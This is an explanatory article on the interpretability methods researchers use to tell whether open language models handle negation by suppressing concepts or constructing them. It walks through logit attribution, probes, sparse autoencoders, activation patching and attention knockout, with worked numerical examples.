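# How researchers find the mechanisms that suppress or construct a concept in open language models

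## What does it mean for a language model to suppress a concept or to construct one?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. After the prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", "dog" is a good prediction and "frog" is a bad one. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, often favour "frog". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to recover the algorithms a network has learned, study how these models arrive at the good prediction when they do.

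*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) proposes two hypotheses about how a model handles prompts of the form "X that is not Y is". Under the Suppression hypothesis, the model promotes everything related to X (animals, for example) and then suppresses the members that have property Y (amphibians). Under the Construction hypothesis, the model first builds a representation of the whole phrase "not Y", which together with X promotes the correct answers. The hypotheses differ on whether the model contains a vector for "not an amphibian". Earlier work gave reasons for both views. Interpretability researchers had found components that lower the score of whatever word they attend to, while some neuroscience research on human negation favours an explicit negated representation. A model can do both, and Zhou and colleagues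 report that the models they examined do.

### From a prompt to a score for every token

A model first splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a vector called an embedding. Each position in the prompt then has a running vector, called the residual stream, that passes through the layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and every layer reads from it and adds its result back in.

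Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to the current one. A head's attention pattern assigns a weight to each of those positions, and separate matrices determine what the head reads there and how it writes it. A head can therefore copy less of a concept when its weight on the relevant word drops, even if its matrices stay the same. The second part, the MLP layer, applies a non-linear function to the vector at each position separately, so it can respond to a combination of features in a way that it doesn't respond to either feature alone.

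After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix. This gives one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Since every layer only adds to the stream, the last vector is a sum:

final state = embedding + sum over all layers of (attention output + MLP output)

The unembedding is a linear map, so each term in the sum contributes separately to each logit (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). A normalisation step rescales the final state just before the unembedding, but researchers usually treat the scale as fixed. They can then calculate how much a particular head raises or lowers the logit for "frog".

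The sum describes a completed run. The technical note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that each term depends non-linearly on the earlier ones, so a researcher who changes the output of layer 10 also changes what later layers contribute. The sum therefore can't be relied on to predict the effect of such a change.

To compare two candidate answers, Zhou and colleagues use the logit difference. For a prompt P and tokens a and b,

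Δ(P; a, b) = logit of a − logit of b,

with both logits taken at the last position of P. Raising *e* to this number gives the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that after "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" the token "dog" receives 0.5 from the embedding, 2 from the attention outputs and 1.5 from the MLP outputs, 4 in all, while "frog" receives 9. The difference of "dog" over "frog" is −5, and "frog" is about 148 times as probable. Now put "not" in the place of "indeed", and let the difference rise to +1, which makes "dog" about 2.7 times as probable as "frog". Two quite different changes could have produced that:

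| Prompt and mechanism | dog | frog | chair | dog − frog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "indeed" | 4 | 9 | 1 | −5 |
| "not", model pushes amphibians down | 4 | 3 | 1 | +1 |
| "not", model pushes other animals up | 10 | 9 | 1 | +1 |

The last column does not distinguish the two mechanisms. The separate logits of "dog" and "frog" are not enough either, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Whether a logit has meaningfully gone up or down therefore depends on a reference, such as the logit of the unrelated token "chair" in the table. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) use the mean logit as their reference.

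### Why "not" cannot simply add its own evidence

Chughtai and his co-authors studied a task that models do solve by addition. They mainly used the open model Pythia-2.8b, with prompts that asked for facts, such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads attend to "Colosseum" and promote words associated with it, including "Italy" and "Rome". Others attend to "country" and promote a range of countries, largely regardless of the building. Both groups promote "Italy", so it gets the highest total score, even where no single component would have selected it.

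Zhou and colleagues observe that negation does not fit this scheme. The word "amphibian" supplies evidence for "frog" and "toad", but "not" can precede any concept, so by itself it doesn't favor any particular one. Adding the evidence from the two words therefore still gives "frog" as the answer.

The effect of "not" on the logits must depend on the word that follows it. If "not" always added the same amounts to the logits, those amounts would have to raise "dog" relative to "frog" to complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" correctly, but lower "dog" relative to "frog" to complete "An animal that is not a mammal is a". No fixed set of amounts can do both, so some component of the model must respond to "not" and the following word together.

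An attention head can put less weight on "amphibian" when "not" comes before it, so that less support for frogs reaches the final position. This would be a form of suppression. An MLP layer can also receive "not" and "amphibian" at the same position and write out something that neither word would have produced alone, as construction requires. In both cases the final state is still a sum of component outputs, but the terms of that sum are no longer independent.

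### What researchers mean by suppression

The word covers several phenomena, and they leave different traces inside a model.

In the most literal sense, a component suppresses a token by making a negative contribution to its logit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) analyses an attention head that does this in GPT-2 Small, an early open model from OpenAI. Given the prefix "All's fair in love and", components in earlier layers predict "love", since the word is already in the text. The head detects that prediction, attends back to the earlier "love", and writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

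A model can retrieve a concept less without any component writing against it. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with their negated versions. On the plain question, certain heads attend to "Spain" and bring support for "Madrid" to the final position. When the question contains "not", the same heads attend to "Spain" less and bring less support for "Madrid".

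Researchers need to measure a head's contribution on each prompt, not just the change between the two, to tell whether the head retrieved the answer less or wrote against it. A change of −2 in a head's contribution to "Madrid" could mean either. If the contribution falls from +3 to +1, the head has retrieved the answer less, and if it falls from 0 to −2, the head has written against it.

The remaining usage concerns behaviour. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) study instructions not to mention something, such as a request to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives. The model succeeds if the word does not appear. They distinguish suppressing a concept from suppressing its expression, since the description may leave out knives while the model's activations still represent them. They also distinguish these instructions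 from negation, as in "not dangerous", which changes what would make a sentence true rather than asking the model to leave something out. Obeying such an instruction is better called compliance. A model could comply by writing against the word, through weaker retrieval, or by choosing details that never bring knives up, so compliance alone is little evidence of which mechanism is involved.

### Construction in a weak and a strong sense

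Construction also has a weak and a strong sense. In the weak sense, a model constructs a concept when it promotes the right kind of answer, such as cities in general for "What is not the capital of Spain?" In the strong sense, it represents the complement of Y, which here is every city except Madrid, and that representation must change when "Spain" is replaced with "France".

Finding weak construction does not distinguish between the two hypotheses, because the Suppression hypothesis includes it. A model that first promotes all animals and then suppresses the amphibians has still promoted the right category. Only strong construction conflicts with an account based on suppression alone.

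In their study of negation, Yoon and colleagues found heads that raise the whole answer category and MLP neurons that raise favoured members of it, such as "Paris". The neurons raise similar members even when the original answer differs. This is construction in the weak sense with a bias added. Raising "Paris" works when the prompt is about Spain but can go wrong when it is about France. Zhou and colleagues, who also studied negation, found attention outputs that promote "solid" when Y is "gas" and "America" when Y is "in Asia". These outputs vary with Y, as the strong sense requires, but "solid" covers only part of "not gas", which also includes liquids.

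### Minimal pairs, and two kinds of evidence

Nearly all of this research uses minimal pairs, two prompts that differ only in the feature under study. Zhou and colleagues paired "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" with the same sentence in which "not" replaced "indeed". Each version has a correct one-token answer, "frog" for the first and "dog" for the second. Their collection has 162 questions in four phrasings, 648 entries in all. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) uses eight templates to create 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences that differ only in the negation. Yoon and colleagues inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six existing benchmarks.

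Paired prompts have nearly the same grammar and general topic, so the effects of these largely cancel when a researcher subtracts one run from the other. This removes a lot that would otherwise get in the way, but it can also remove something worth knowing. Chughtai and colleagues make this criticism of earlier work on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The researchers had measured the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John", so they could explain how the model chose between the names, but not why it predicted a name at all. The same problem arises with negation. A component that raises "dog" and "frog" equally doesn't change their logit difference, so researchers need to include tokens from outside the category to detect weak construction.

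Evidence about what happens inside a pair of runs is either observational or causal. Observational evidence comes from reading weights, attention patterns or activations while the model runs undisturbed, and it can be misleading. For example, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the prompt from the model's activations. Ferrando and colleagues stress that even a very accurate probe shows only a correlation. The activations may encode that the sentence contains "not" even if no later layer uses that information.

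Causal evidence comes from changing an activation and measuring the effect on the output. Al Mofael and colleagues copied activations from GPT-2 Small's run on an affirmative sentence into its run on the negated version, and ranked the attention heads by how much this changed the prediction. They then zeroed the outputs of the top-ranked heads on held-out sentences to test whether those heads affected the output or merely correlated with negation. Zeroing randomly chosen heads made almost no difference, which suggests that the effect of zeroing the top-ranked heads was not just a result of damaging the model.

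An intervention of this kind shows that a component matters, but does not by itself identify the mechanism. In the table above, suppose one component either lowers the "frog" logit by 6 or raises the "dog" logit by 6. If the rest of the model does not react, deleting that component returns the logit difference to −5 in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to look at what the component wrote, which is again observational evidence.

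Both kinds of evidence require access to the model's internals, which in practice means open weights. Yoon and colleagues gave their questions to two closed models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, and could record whether the answers changed under negation, but they studied the mechanism in four open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Zhou and colleagues analyzed Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in detail, using versions without instruction tuning to study what pre-training alone produces. The models whose internals these negation studies examined have at most about 12 billion parameters, and it remains an assumption that much larger models handle "not" in the same way.

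## What can be read from a model's activations and weights without changing them?

When an open model completes "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" with "dog", a researcher can save every attention weight and vector it computed. Few of these numbers can be interpreted on their own, because each vector has thousands of entries and no single entry represents the concept of a frog. Researchers have several methods for interpreting them, and each rests on assumptions that matter when judging whether the model suppressed or constructed a concept.

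### Attention patterns and attention attribution

The attention pattern is the easiest thing to read. At each position, a head's weights over that position and the earlier ones add up to 1. If a head at the final position puts most of its weight on "amphibian", it is tempting to conclude that the head is fetching information about amphibians. But the weight is only one factor in what the head moves. Ferrando and colleagues write the output of a head at position i as

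head output at i = sum over positions j of a(i, j) · x(j) · W_OV

Here a(i, j) is the attention weight, x(j) is the vector at position j, and W_OV combines the head's reading and writing matrices. If x(j) · W_OV is very short, a large weight on position j moves almost nothing. Some invented numbers for one head at the final position:

| Source token | Attention weight | Length of x(j) · W_OV | Length of what the head moves |
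|---|---|---|---|
| first token | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| "animal" | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| "amphibian" | 0.15 | 4 | 0.60 |

"Amphibian" gets less than a fifth of the weight that the first token gets, but supplies 7.5 times as much of the output.

The large weight on the first token is realistic. In six open models, Zhou and colleagues found that between 63.9% and 79.5% of the attention from the last token of their prompts went to the first token and the last token itself combined, averaged over all layers and heads. Earlier research suggests that heads attend to the first token by default when they have no particular function to perform. Much of any attention pattern may therefore come from heads that have little effect.

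Researchers often want the contribution of a whole phrase rather than one token. For a group of source tokens G and a destination t, Yoon and colleagues compute, in each layer,

c(G → t) = sum over heads of W_O · (sum over tokens s in G of a(t, s) · v(s))

Attention attribution uses the value vector v(s), which a head extracts from position s, and the output projection W_O, which maps that vector back into the residual stream. Yoon and colleagues don't rescale the attention weights to add up to 1 within the group, so the contribution of "Spain" shrinks when a head attends elsewhere. A lower total could also come from a change in the value vectors. In their negation study, they had to alter the attention weights and the value vectors separately to find that the attention weights were mainly responsible.

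The length of a token's contribution can also mislead, because two tokens may supply long vectors that point in opposite directions and mostly cancel when the head adds them. Ferrando and colleagues describe methods that instead measure how close each token's contribution is to the head's full output.

The vector at a word's position can also hold information from earlier words. By the middle layers, other heads have added such information to the vector at "amphibian". Yoon and colleagues found that the effect of "not" reaches the final position mainly through other prompt tokens, such as "the capital of", and hardly at all directly. Computing only the attention contribution from "not" to the final position would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that the word barely mattered.

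The formula also depends on the architecture. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the models that Yoon and colleagues studied, combines ordinary attention layers with linear-attention layers, which write to a running memory instead of weighting each earlier position by a softmax. For the linear-attention layers, the researchers kept only the value vectors of the chosen tokens and left the queries, keys and gates unchanged. The resulting contributions are analogous to the ones above but not the same quantity.

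### The logit lens and direct logit attribution

Attention attribution gives a vector and a length. To find out which words that vector favours, researchers project it onto the vocabulary, a technique that a writer known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 as the logit lens. For an internal vector z and a token t,

lens score of t = (z / σ) · u(t)

where u(t) is the token's vector in the unembedding matrix and σ is the scale of the final normalisation step. In a toy model with two-dimensional vectors and σ = 1, suppose that u(dog) = (1, 0) and u(frog) = (−1, 1). A head that writes (2, 1) then adds 2 to the logit of "dog" and takes 1 from the logit of "frog".

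If z is the whole residual stream after layer 10, the scores are the prediction the model would make if it skipped all later layers. If z is the output of one component, the scores are that component's direct contribution to the final logits, and the method is called direct logit attribution. Researchers apply it to a layer, a head, a single MLP neuron, or the content that one head brings from one source position, then usually look at the tokens with the highest and lowest scores.

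In one such list, from a question about a colour, Yoon and colleagues found that a head in Gemma 3-12B-IT gave high scores to "color", "colour" and "pigment", which suggests that it supports the category and not a particular answer. However, the list from one head may not match the model's answer. Under negation, the output of another head shifted away from variants of the original answer, "Red", and towards words related to black, but the model answered "Blue".

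Researchers treat the scale σ as fixed, but they must choose which vector to compute it from. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, a study of how models list several answers without repeating one, Yan and Jia (2025) compute σ from the final hidden state rather than from the component's own output. Using the component's own output would scale a nearly zero output up to the same size as a large one.

Direct logit attribution holds σ fixed, so it misses the influence a component has by changing σ. A component can increase σ by writing a long vector that favours no token. This shrinks the other components' contributions and makes the prediction less confident, but the component still scores zero for every token.

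A lens reading also shows only a component's direct contribution to the answer. A head that carries "not" to the position of "amphibian" writes nothing at the final position, so it makes no direct contribution, however important it is. McDougall and colleagues traced the routes by which their copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 Small affects the model's loss and found that most of the effect goes straight to the logits. A lens reading therefore covers most of what that head does, but researchers have to check this for each component.

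Early layers cause the most trouble. The unembedding matrix translates the vectors of the last layer, and there is no guarantee that layer 3 arranges its information in the same way. Yan and Jia warn that the logit lens may be less reliable there, and Ferrando and colleagues note that in some models it fails to produce plausible predictions. Belrose and co-authors proposed a correction in 2023, the tuned lens. It applies a learned matrix A and a learned vector b, different for each layer, before the usual projection:

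tuned lens at layer l = unembedding of the normalised vector (A_l · h_l + b_l)

Researchers fit A and b so that the result comes close to the model's final prediction. This makes early layers easier to read, but it can make suppression appear in an earlier layer than the one that carries it out. If later layers regularly lower "frog" after a certain kind of early state, the learned map can reproduce that lowering when it is applied to the early state. The plain lens doesn't have this problem, and both Zhou and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues used it in their 2026 studies of negation, mostly on middle and late layers, where it is more reliable.

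### Token Lens

Yan and Jia combine attention attribution with the logit lens in a method they call Token Lens. They choose a span of the prompt, such as the name of a country or an answer the model has already given. For each head, they multiply the value vector of each token in the span by its attention weight and sum the results. They then concatenate these sums across all the heads in the layer, apply the output projection, and unembed the resulting vector using the scale of the final hidden state. This gives every word in the vocabulary a score that depends only on what attention brought from the span.

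They applied this to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct while the models listed three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. An ordinary lens reading of the attention output showed the answers' logits rising slightly at layer 25, and Token Lens traced that rise to the subject of the question. In the last layers, Token Lens separated two opposing contributions that a reading of the whole attention output would have added together. Attention to the previous answers lowered their logits, while attention from the last token to itself raised the logits of all three answers.

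Token Lens applies only to attention. An MLP layer's output can't be divided among source tokens, so Yan and Jia had to block attention to a span and measure how the MLP outputs changed, which is an intervention. They also score only the first token of each answer, so two films whose titles begin with the same token would look identical.

### Why "promoted" and "suppressed" need a baseline

Yan and Jia read a positive score as promotion and a negative score as suppression. This convention is natural, but zero has no special meaning on the logit scale. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "dog", "frog" and "chair", and their logits are 3, 4 and 1 before a component acts.

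| What the component adds | dog | frog | chair | dog − frog | P(dog) | P(frog) | P(chair) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3 | 4 | 1 | −1 | 25.9% | 70.5% | 3.5% |
| +2 to "dog" | 5 | 4 | 1 | +1 | 72.1% | 26.5% | 1.3% |
| −2 to "frog" | 3 | 2 | 1 | +1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| −2 to "frog" and "chair" | 3 | 2 | −1 | +1 | 72.1% | 26.5% | 1.3% |

Raising the logit of "dog" by 2 has the same effect on the logit difference, "dog" minus "frog", as lowering the logit of "frog" by 2. In general, if a component adds p to the "dog" logit and q to the "frog" logit, the difference changes by p − q. A change of 2 could mean p = 2 and q = 0, p = 0 and q = −2, or even p = −1 and q = −3, where both logits fall. Measuring the logit difference more precisely cannot recover p and q separately.

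The unrelated word helps to some extent. "Chair" drops to 1.3% when the component raises "dog", and climbs to 9.0% when it lowers "frog". But the last row of the table has exactly the same probabilities as the row in which "dog" gains 2, because its logits are the same three numbers with 2 subtracted from each. The softmax ignores such a shift:

e^(logit + k) / sum of all e^(logit + k) = e^(logit) / sum of all e^(logit)

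since the factor e^k cancels. "The component promotes dog" and "the component suppresses everything except dog" are therefore two descriptions of one and the same effect on the output.

This affects the sign of a lens score. Subtracting the same vector m from every token's unembedding vector shifts all the logits at a given position by the same amount, so the model makes the same predictions. But a component's lens score for "frog" changes from z · u(frog) to z · u(frog) − z · m (leaving out the scale σ), and a suitable m would turn a score of zero clearly negative. The sign of a single score therefore depends partly on an arbitrary feature of how the model stores its weights.

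A stated baseline removes this ambiguity. Chughtai and colleagues use the mean logit, which moves with any uniform shift, but most of the vocabulary it averages is irrelevant to the question. Comparing "frog" with other animals is narrower and shows whether amphibians fell relative to the rest of the category. Researchers can also report the log-probability of each answer. When Yoon and colleagues amplified the changes that negation causes in 256 neurons of Gemma 3-12B-IT, the log-probability of the alternative answer fell by 1.06 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), while that of the original answer fell by 8.26. The gap between them therefore grew by 7.20 nats, which on its own could be mistaken for evidence that the neurons promote the alternative. Log-probabilities are still relative to the whole vocabulary, so a fall can also mean that some third word has gained.

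Uniform shifts do not affect lists of top and bottom tokens, since adding a constant to every score does not change the order. But every vector has ten lowest-scoring tokens, even the output of a component whose only notable effect is to raise the scores of a few words. Finding "frog" and "toad" at the bottom is still informative, because thousands of other words could have been there, but it does not show how far below the other words they scored. The counts of promoted and suppressed words that Zhou and colleagues report for negation are based on lists of this kind.

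### Contrastive attribution

A component may favour "dog" over "frog" on every prompt about animals, whether or not the prompt contains "not". Direct logit attribution gives it credit for the answer even though it plays no part in negation. Zhou and colleagues use contrastive attribution to remove such constant preferences. They define an answer direction,

d = u(correct answer to the negated prompt) − u(correct answer to the positive prompt)

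and measure how far each component's output, after the final normalisation, points along it. They do this in two runs and subtract:

contrastive score = contribution along d in run A − contribution along d in run B

For example, an MLP layer might add 1.5 to the "dog" logit and 1.0 to the "frog" logit on the "indeed" prompt, and 3.0 to "dog" and 0.5 to "frog" on the "not" prompt. Its contribution along d rises from 0.5 to 2.5, so it scores 2. The score is again a difference of logits, so it has the limit described above and doesn't show that "dog" gained 1.5 while "frog" lost 0.5. And a positive score doesn't mean that the component favours the right answer. A head whose contribution goes from −3 to −1 also scores 2, although it favours "frog" in both runs.

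The two runs generally have different final states, and therefore different values of the scale σ. If each run uses its own σ, the scores of all components add up exactly to the change in the logit difference, but a component that wrote the same vector in both runs can still get a nonzero score. If both runs share one σ, that component scores zero, but the scores no longer add up exactly to the change. Yoon and colleagues chose a shared scale for their paired lens readings, which suits measuring how a component's output differs between runs.

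Zhou and colleagues made two such comparisons in Llama-3.1-8B. They compared the negated prompt with the positive one, and with a run on the same negated prompt in which they stopped attention from bringing in content from elsewhere. They kept the MLP layers that scored in the top ten in both comparisons, which lay roughly between layers 17 and 25. A layer is less likely to meet this requirement because of a peculiarity of one comparison.

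### Reading a head's function from its weights

Everything so far describes particular prompts. A head that suppresses words in one text may do something different in the next, and no collection of prompts covers every case. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, derive a head's function from its weights, without running the model. They multiply the embedding matrix E, the head's value-output matrix (the W_OV above) and the unembedding matrix U:

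M = E · W_OV · U

M has a row and a column for every token. The entry in row s and column t estimates how strongly the head raises t when it attends to s. To test whether a head maps countries to their capitals, Elhelo and Geva take pairs such as France and Paris and count how often the capital's entry is among the k highest in the country's row, with k = 10 for most relations and models. They credit the head with the relation if this holds for at least 15% of the pairs. To test for suppression, they look at the highest entries of −M, where a head that lowers "Paris" when it attends to "France" counts as suppressing the capital. Both tests use only the ranking within each row, so adding the same number to every entry in a row does not change the result.

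They applied the method, called MAPS, to 20 relations and six models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama-3.1 70B. Among the heads that implemented at least one relation, between 20% and 36% implemented a suppressive one. Some of the relations could also help construct a concept. For example, a head that maps words to their antonyms might help turn "not hot" into "cold", although it would need other components to make it do so only after "not".

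Elhelo and Geva compared what each head would write, judging by its weights, with what it wrote when the model ran. They gave the models prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recorded which tokens each head's output favoured. In Llama-3.1 8B, scores from the weights and from the real outputs correlated at 0.90 for antonyms when each head could attend only to the word itself, and at 0.86 in ordinary context. For mapping a word to its last letter, the correlation was 0.67, falling to 0.36 in context. When they removed the heads that scored highest for capitals in Pythia 12B, accuracy on that relation fell from 97% to zero, while removing random heads left it at 95%.

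McDougall and colleagues had earlier read their GPT-2 Small head in much the same way, after passing each token through the model's first MLP layer to get a more realistic input. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten that the head would suppress most when attending to it. In cases from real text where the head attended strongly to a word, that word was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time, so the weights predicted the head's behaviour fairly well.

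MAPS leaves out the matrices that determine where a head attends. A head can have a strongly suppressive M that has no effect on negated prompts because the head doesn't attend to the relevant word. Elhelo and Geva also note that the method covers only relations that pairs of tokens can express. "Not an amphibian" is not a token, so no row of M stands for it. They add that the method identifies fewer functions in early layers, whose vectors may not yet be expressed in terms of output words.

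### Probes

A probe can detect information that no single word expresses. Zhou and colleagues trained one to detect the presence of "not". They took the vector at the last token of the phrase Y, such as "amphibian", from the negated and positive prompts in each pair. They reduced these vectors to the two dimensions along which they varied most, then found the direction in that plane that best separated negated prompts from positive ones. They projected the vectors from every layer onto this direction and measured how well a classifier could tell the two kinds of prompt apart in test data. By layer 4, its accuracy was close to perfect.

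This is good evidence that information about "not" is present at the position of "amphibian" from early on, but it does not show that the model has built "not an amphibian". One direction separated the prompts across many different phrases Y, as one would expect if the vector were the sum of a part for "amphibian" and a part for "not". Zhou and colleagues consider this plausible. If so, the model has not yet combined the two parts by either suppression or construction.

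A probe's accuracy also does not depend on whether later layers use the information. In another example with two-dimensional vectors, the "indeed" prompt gives (1, 0) and the "not" prompt gives (1, 1). A probe that reads the second coordinate classifies both prompts correctly, even if all later layers read only the first coordinate and "not" therefore has no effect on the output.

A flexible probe with enough training data may reach high accuracy by learning the task itself, even if the activations make the task no easier. Ferrando and colleagues describe a control in which researchers randomise the labels and train the same kind of probe again. If the new probe is also accurate, the original probe's accuracy is little evidence about the model. Low accuracy is also inconclusive, because a linear probe can miss information that the model encodes non-linearly.

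### Sparse autoencoders

A probe requires the researcher to name a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own list of directions, called latents, from a large number of activations. Its encoder computes how active each latent is, and its decoder adds up the latents' directions in those proportions to rebuild the original vector z:

z = a1 · f1 + a2 · f2 + … + constant + error

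Here the a's are the activations and the f's are the learned directions. During training, a penalty on the activations keeps most of them at zero. Zhou and colleagues point out that an MLP layer in a current model typically has more than 10,000 neurons, while an SAE can leave a researcher with fewer than 100 active latents to examine. Because the latents add up, researchers can compute a separate lens reading and contrastive score for each one.

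Zhou and colleagues used existing SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B to examine the MLP layers they had selected. After the prompt "Here is a list of operating systems that are not open source:", a latent in layer 21 promoted "Win", "Windows" and ".exe". For things that are not gases at room temperature, a latent in layer 22 promoted "metal", "silver" and "metallic". The latents promoted tokens related to the concept, but the tokens they demoted were mostly uninterpretable. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that construction is the stronger of the two mechanisms. This is weak evidence, because a latent could modestly demote the relevant tokens even if the tokens it demotes most are uninterpretable.

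The yield was also low. The researchers inspected some 50 latents by hand for each of about 20 prompts and found 13 interpretable ones, which covered 8 of the prompts. For the other prompts, they could not interpret the latents, or the error term accounted for the whole effect.

If the part of the vector that represents "not an amphibian" falls into the error term, inspecting the latents will not reveal it. Ferrando and colleagues cite research in which the error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and other research in which it changed the model's predictions much more than random noise did. The training penalty also tends to make the latents' activations too small, so researchers underestimate what a latent contributes.

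A readable latent can also be less specific than it looks. The one that promotes "Windows" might represent software that is not open source, or it might activate whenever a text is about Windows. Its top tokens would be the same either way, so researchers would have to check which other prompts activate it. Even then, later layers may not use what the latent encodes, just as they may not use what an accurate probe detects.

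## What do interventions on a model's activations show that readouts cannot?

Researchers change an activation and measure the effect on the output to find out whether later layers use the information that a probe or a latent detects. They can replace the activation with its value from another run, remove part of it, or add a vector to it. These interventions disturb the model differently, so a component that looks essential under one can look irrelevant under another.

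### Activation patching on one minimal pair

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe activation patching as three runs of a model. The researcher runs a clean prompt and saves its activations, runs a corrupted prompt and records the output, then runs the corrupted prompt again with one activation replaced by the saved one. Let the clean prompt be "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and let the corrupted one have "indeed" in place of "not". As in the first example of this kind, the logit difference of "dog" over "frog" is +1 with "not" and −5 with "indeed". Suppose that copying one head's output from the "not" run into the "indeed" run raises the difference from −5 to −2. Then

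normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (−2 + 5) / (1 + 5) = 0.5

The patch has closed half of the gap. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Unlike direct logit attribution, the score includes everything later layers do in response to the patch, so it also reflects the effect of a head that only carries "not" to the position of "amphibian".

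A researcher can also copy the head's output the other way, from the "indeed" run into the "not" run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the first direction denoising and the second noising. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two can disagree completely. Suppose that two heads, A and B, together account for the whole gap of 6, and the researcher patches only A:

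| How A and B combine | Denoising A: −5 becomes | Gap restored | Noising A: +1 becomes | Gap lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| each adds 3 | −2 | 50% | −2 | 50% |
| the model needs both | −5 | 0% | −5 | 100% |
| either is enough | +1 | 100% | +1 | 0% |

Denoising alone would miss head A in the second row, and noising alone would miss it in the third. Real models have cases similar to the third row, where backup heads partly take over when another head fails.

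A component can be sufficient to restore an output even when earlier components did part of the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are necessary. But denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", because its saved activation already includes the result of the earlier steps. Similarly, a late layer that restores "dog" might only be passing on a representation of "not an amphibian" that earlier layers built.

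The result also depends on what differs between the prompts. When only "not" changes, both runs contain "amphibian", so a head that carries "not" may restore the answer by itself. If the corrupted prompt also replaced "amphibian", that head would no longer be enough. Patching, like other comparisons of minimal pairs, misses components that behave identically in both runs.

### Path patching

An ordinary patch affects every later component that reads the changed activation. In path patching, researchers let the change reach only a chosen target. They can then tell whether a head affects the output only through a later MLP layer, or directly while the MLP layer boosts or cancels its signal. These two cases look the same under ordinary patching. For negation, path patching could distinguish a head that directly makes "frog" less likely from one that causes an MLP layer to make "dog" more likely.

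Zhou and colleagues used a modified version in which they ran the negated prompt and, in a window of several layers, replaced the attention outputs at the last position with those from the positive prompt. In the other layers, they kept the attention patterns fixed but recomputed the MLP outputs. The MLP layers could therefore respond to the patch, but the attention patterns of later heads could not change. They then counted how often the model's preference flipped to the answer for the positive prompt.

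Yoon and colleagues patched a narrower route, the contribution that attention brings from one group of tokens to one position:

new attention output = current output − current contribution + contribution from the paired run

The experiments covered both directions, for routes starting at the negation word and routes ending at the final position. Each experiment tested one route, but routes can interact in later layers, so the results show which routes matter but do not establish that information travels along them in one fixed sequence.

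### Ablation, attention knockout and Attention Sinking

Ablation removes an activation instead of swapping it. Zero ablation, the simplest version, sets it to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation. The choice between them can reverse a conclusion about suppression. Suppose a head adds 4 to the "frog" logit on average but only 3 on the "not" prompt, and no later component responds to the ablation. Zeroing the head lowers "frog" by 3, which correctly shows that the head supports "frog". Only mean ablation bears on what "not" changed. It raises "frog" by 1 because the head supports "frog" less than usual on this prompt.

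Ablation also destroys information unrelated to the research question. A head's output may encode the text's language or the sentence type as well as the negation, and the model may fail because it lost any of these. Patching between the members of a minimal pair leaves most of the unrelated information in place.

Attention knockout, which Geva and co-authors proposed in 2023, blocks attention to chosen tokens and leaves the rest of the head intact. Zhou and colleagues' Attention Sinking is a severe form of it. When they sink a head, the current token can attend only to itself and to the first token, which in their prompts is a marker for the beginning of the text. The head can no longer bring in information from any other position. If the block acts before the softmax, as it usually does, the remaining weights grow so that they again add up to 1. With invented weights for a head at the last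 token:

| Source token | Unchanged | "amphibian" knocked out | Attention Sinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| first token | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| "not" | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0 |
| "amphibian" | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| last token itself | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation is equivalent to knocking out attention to all tokens except the first and the current one. They keep those two because the pair already receives 63.9% to 79.5% of the last token's attention in the six models, so restricting a head to them should keep the model closer to its ordinary state than zeroing the head would. But the percentages are averages over all heads and layers. The heads that matter for negation presumably attend to other tokens more than the average head does, so the restriction would change them more.

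Attention Sinking results are easier to interpret than those of patching from the positive prompt. If such a patch makes the model answer "frog", the model may have lost information about "not", or the patch may have added support for "frog". Attention Sinking adds nothing from another prompt, so the loss of information about "not" is the more likely explanation. This isn't certain, because the head also moves more information from the two tokens it can still attend to.

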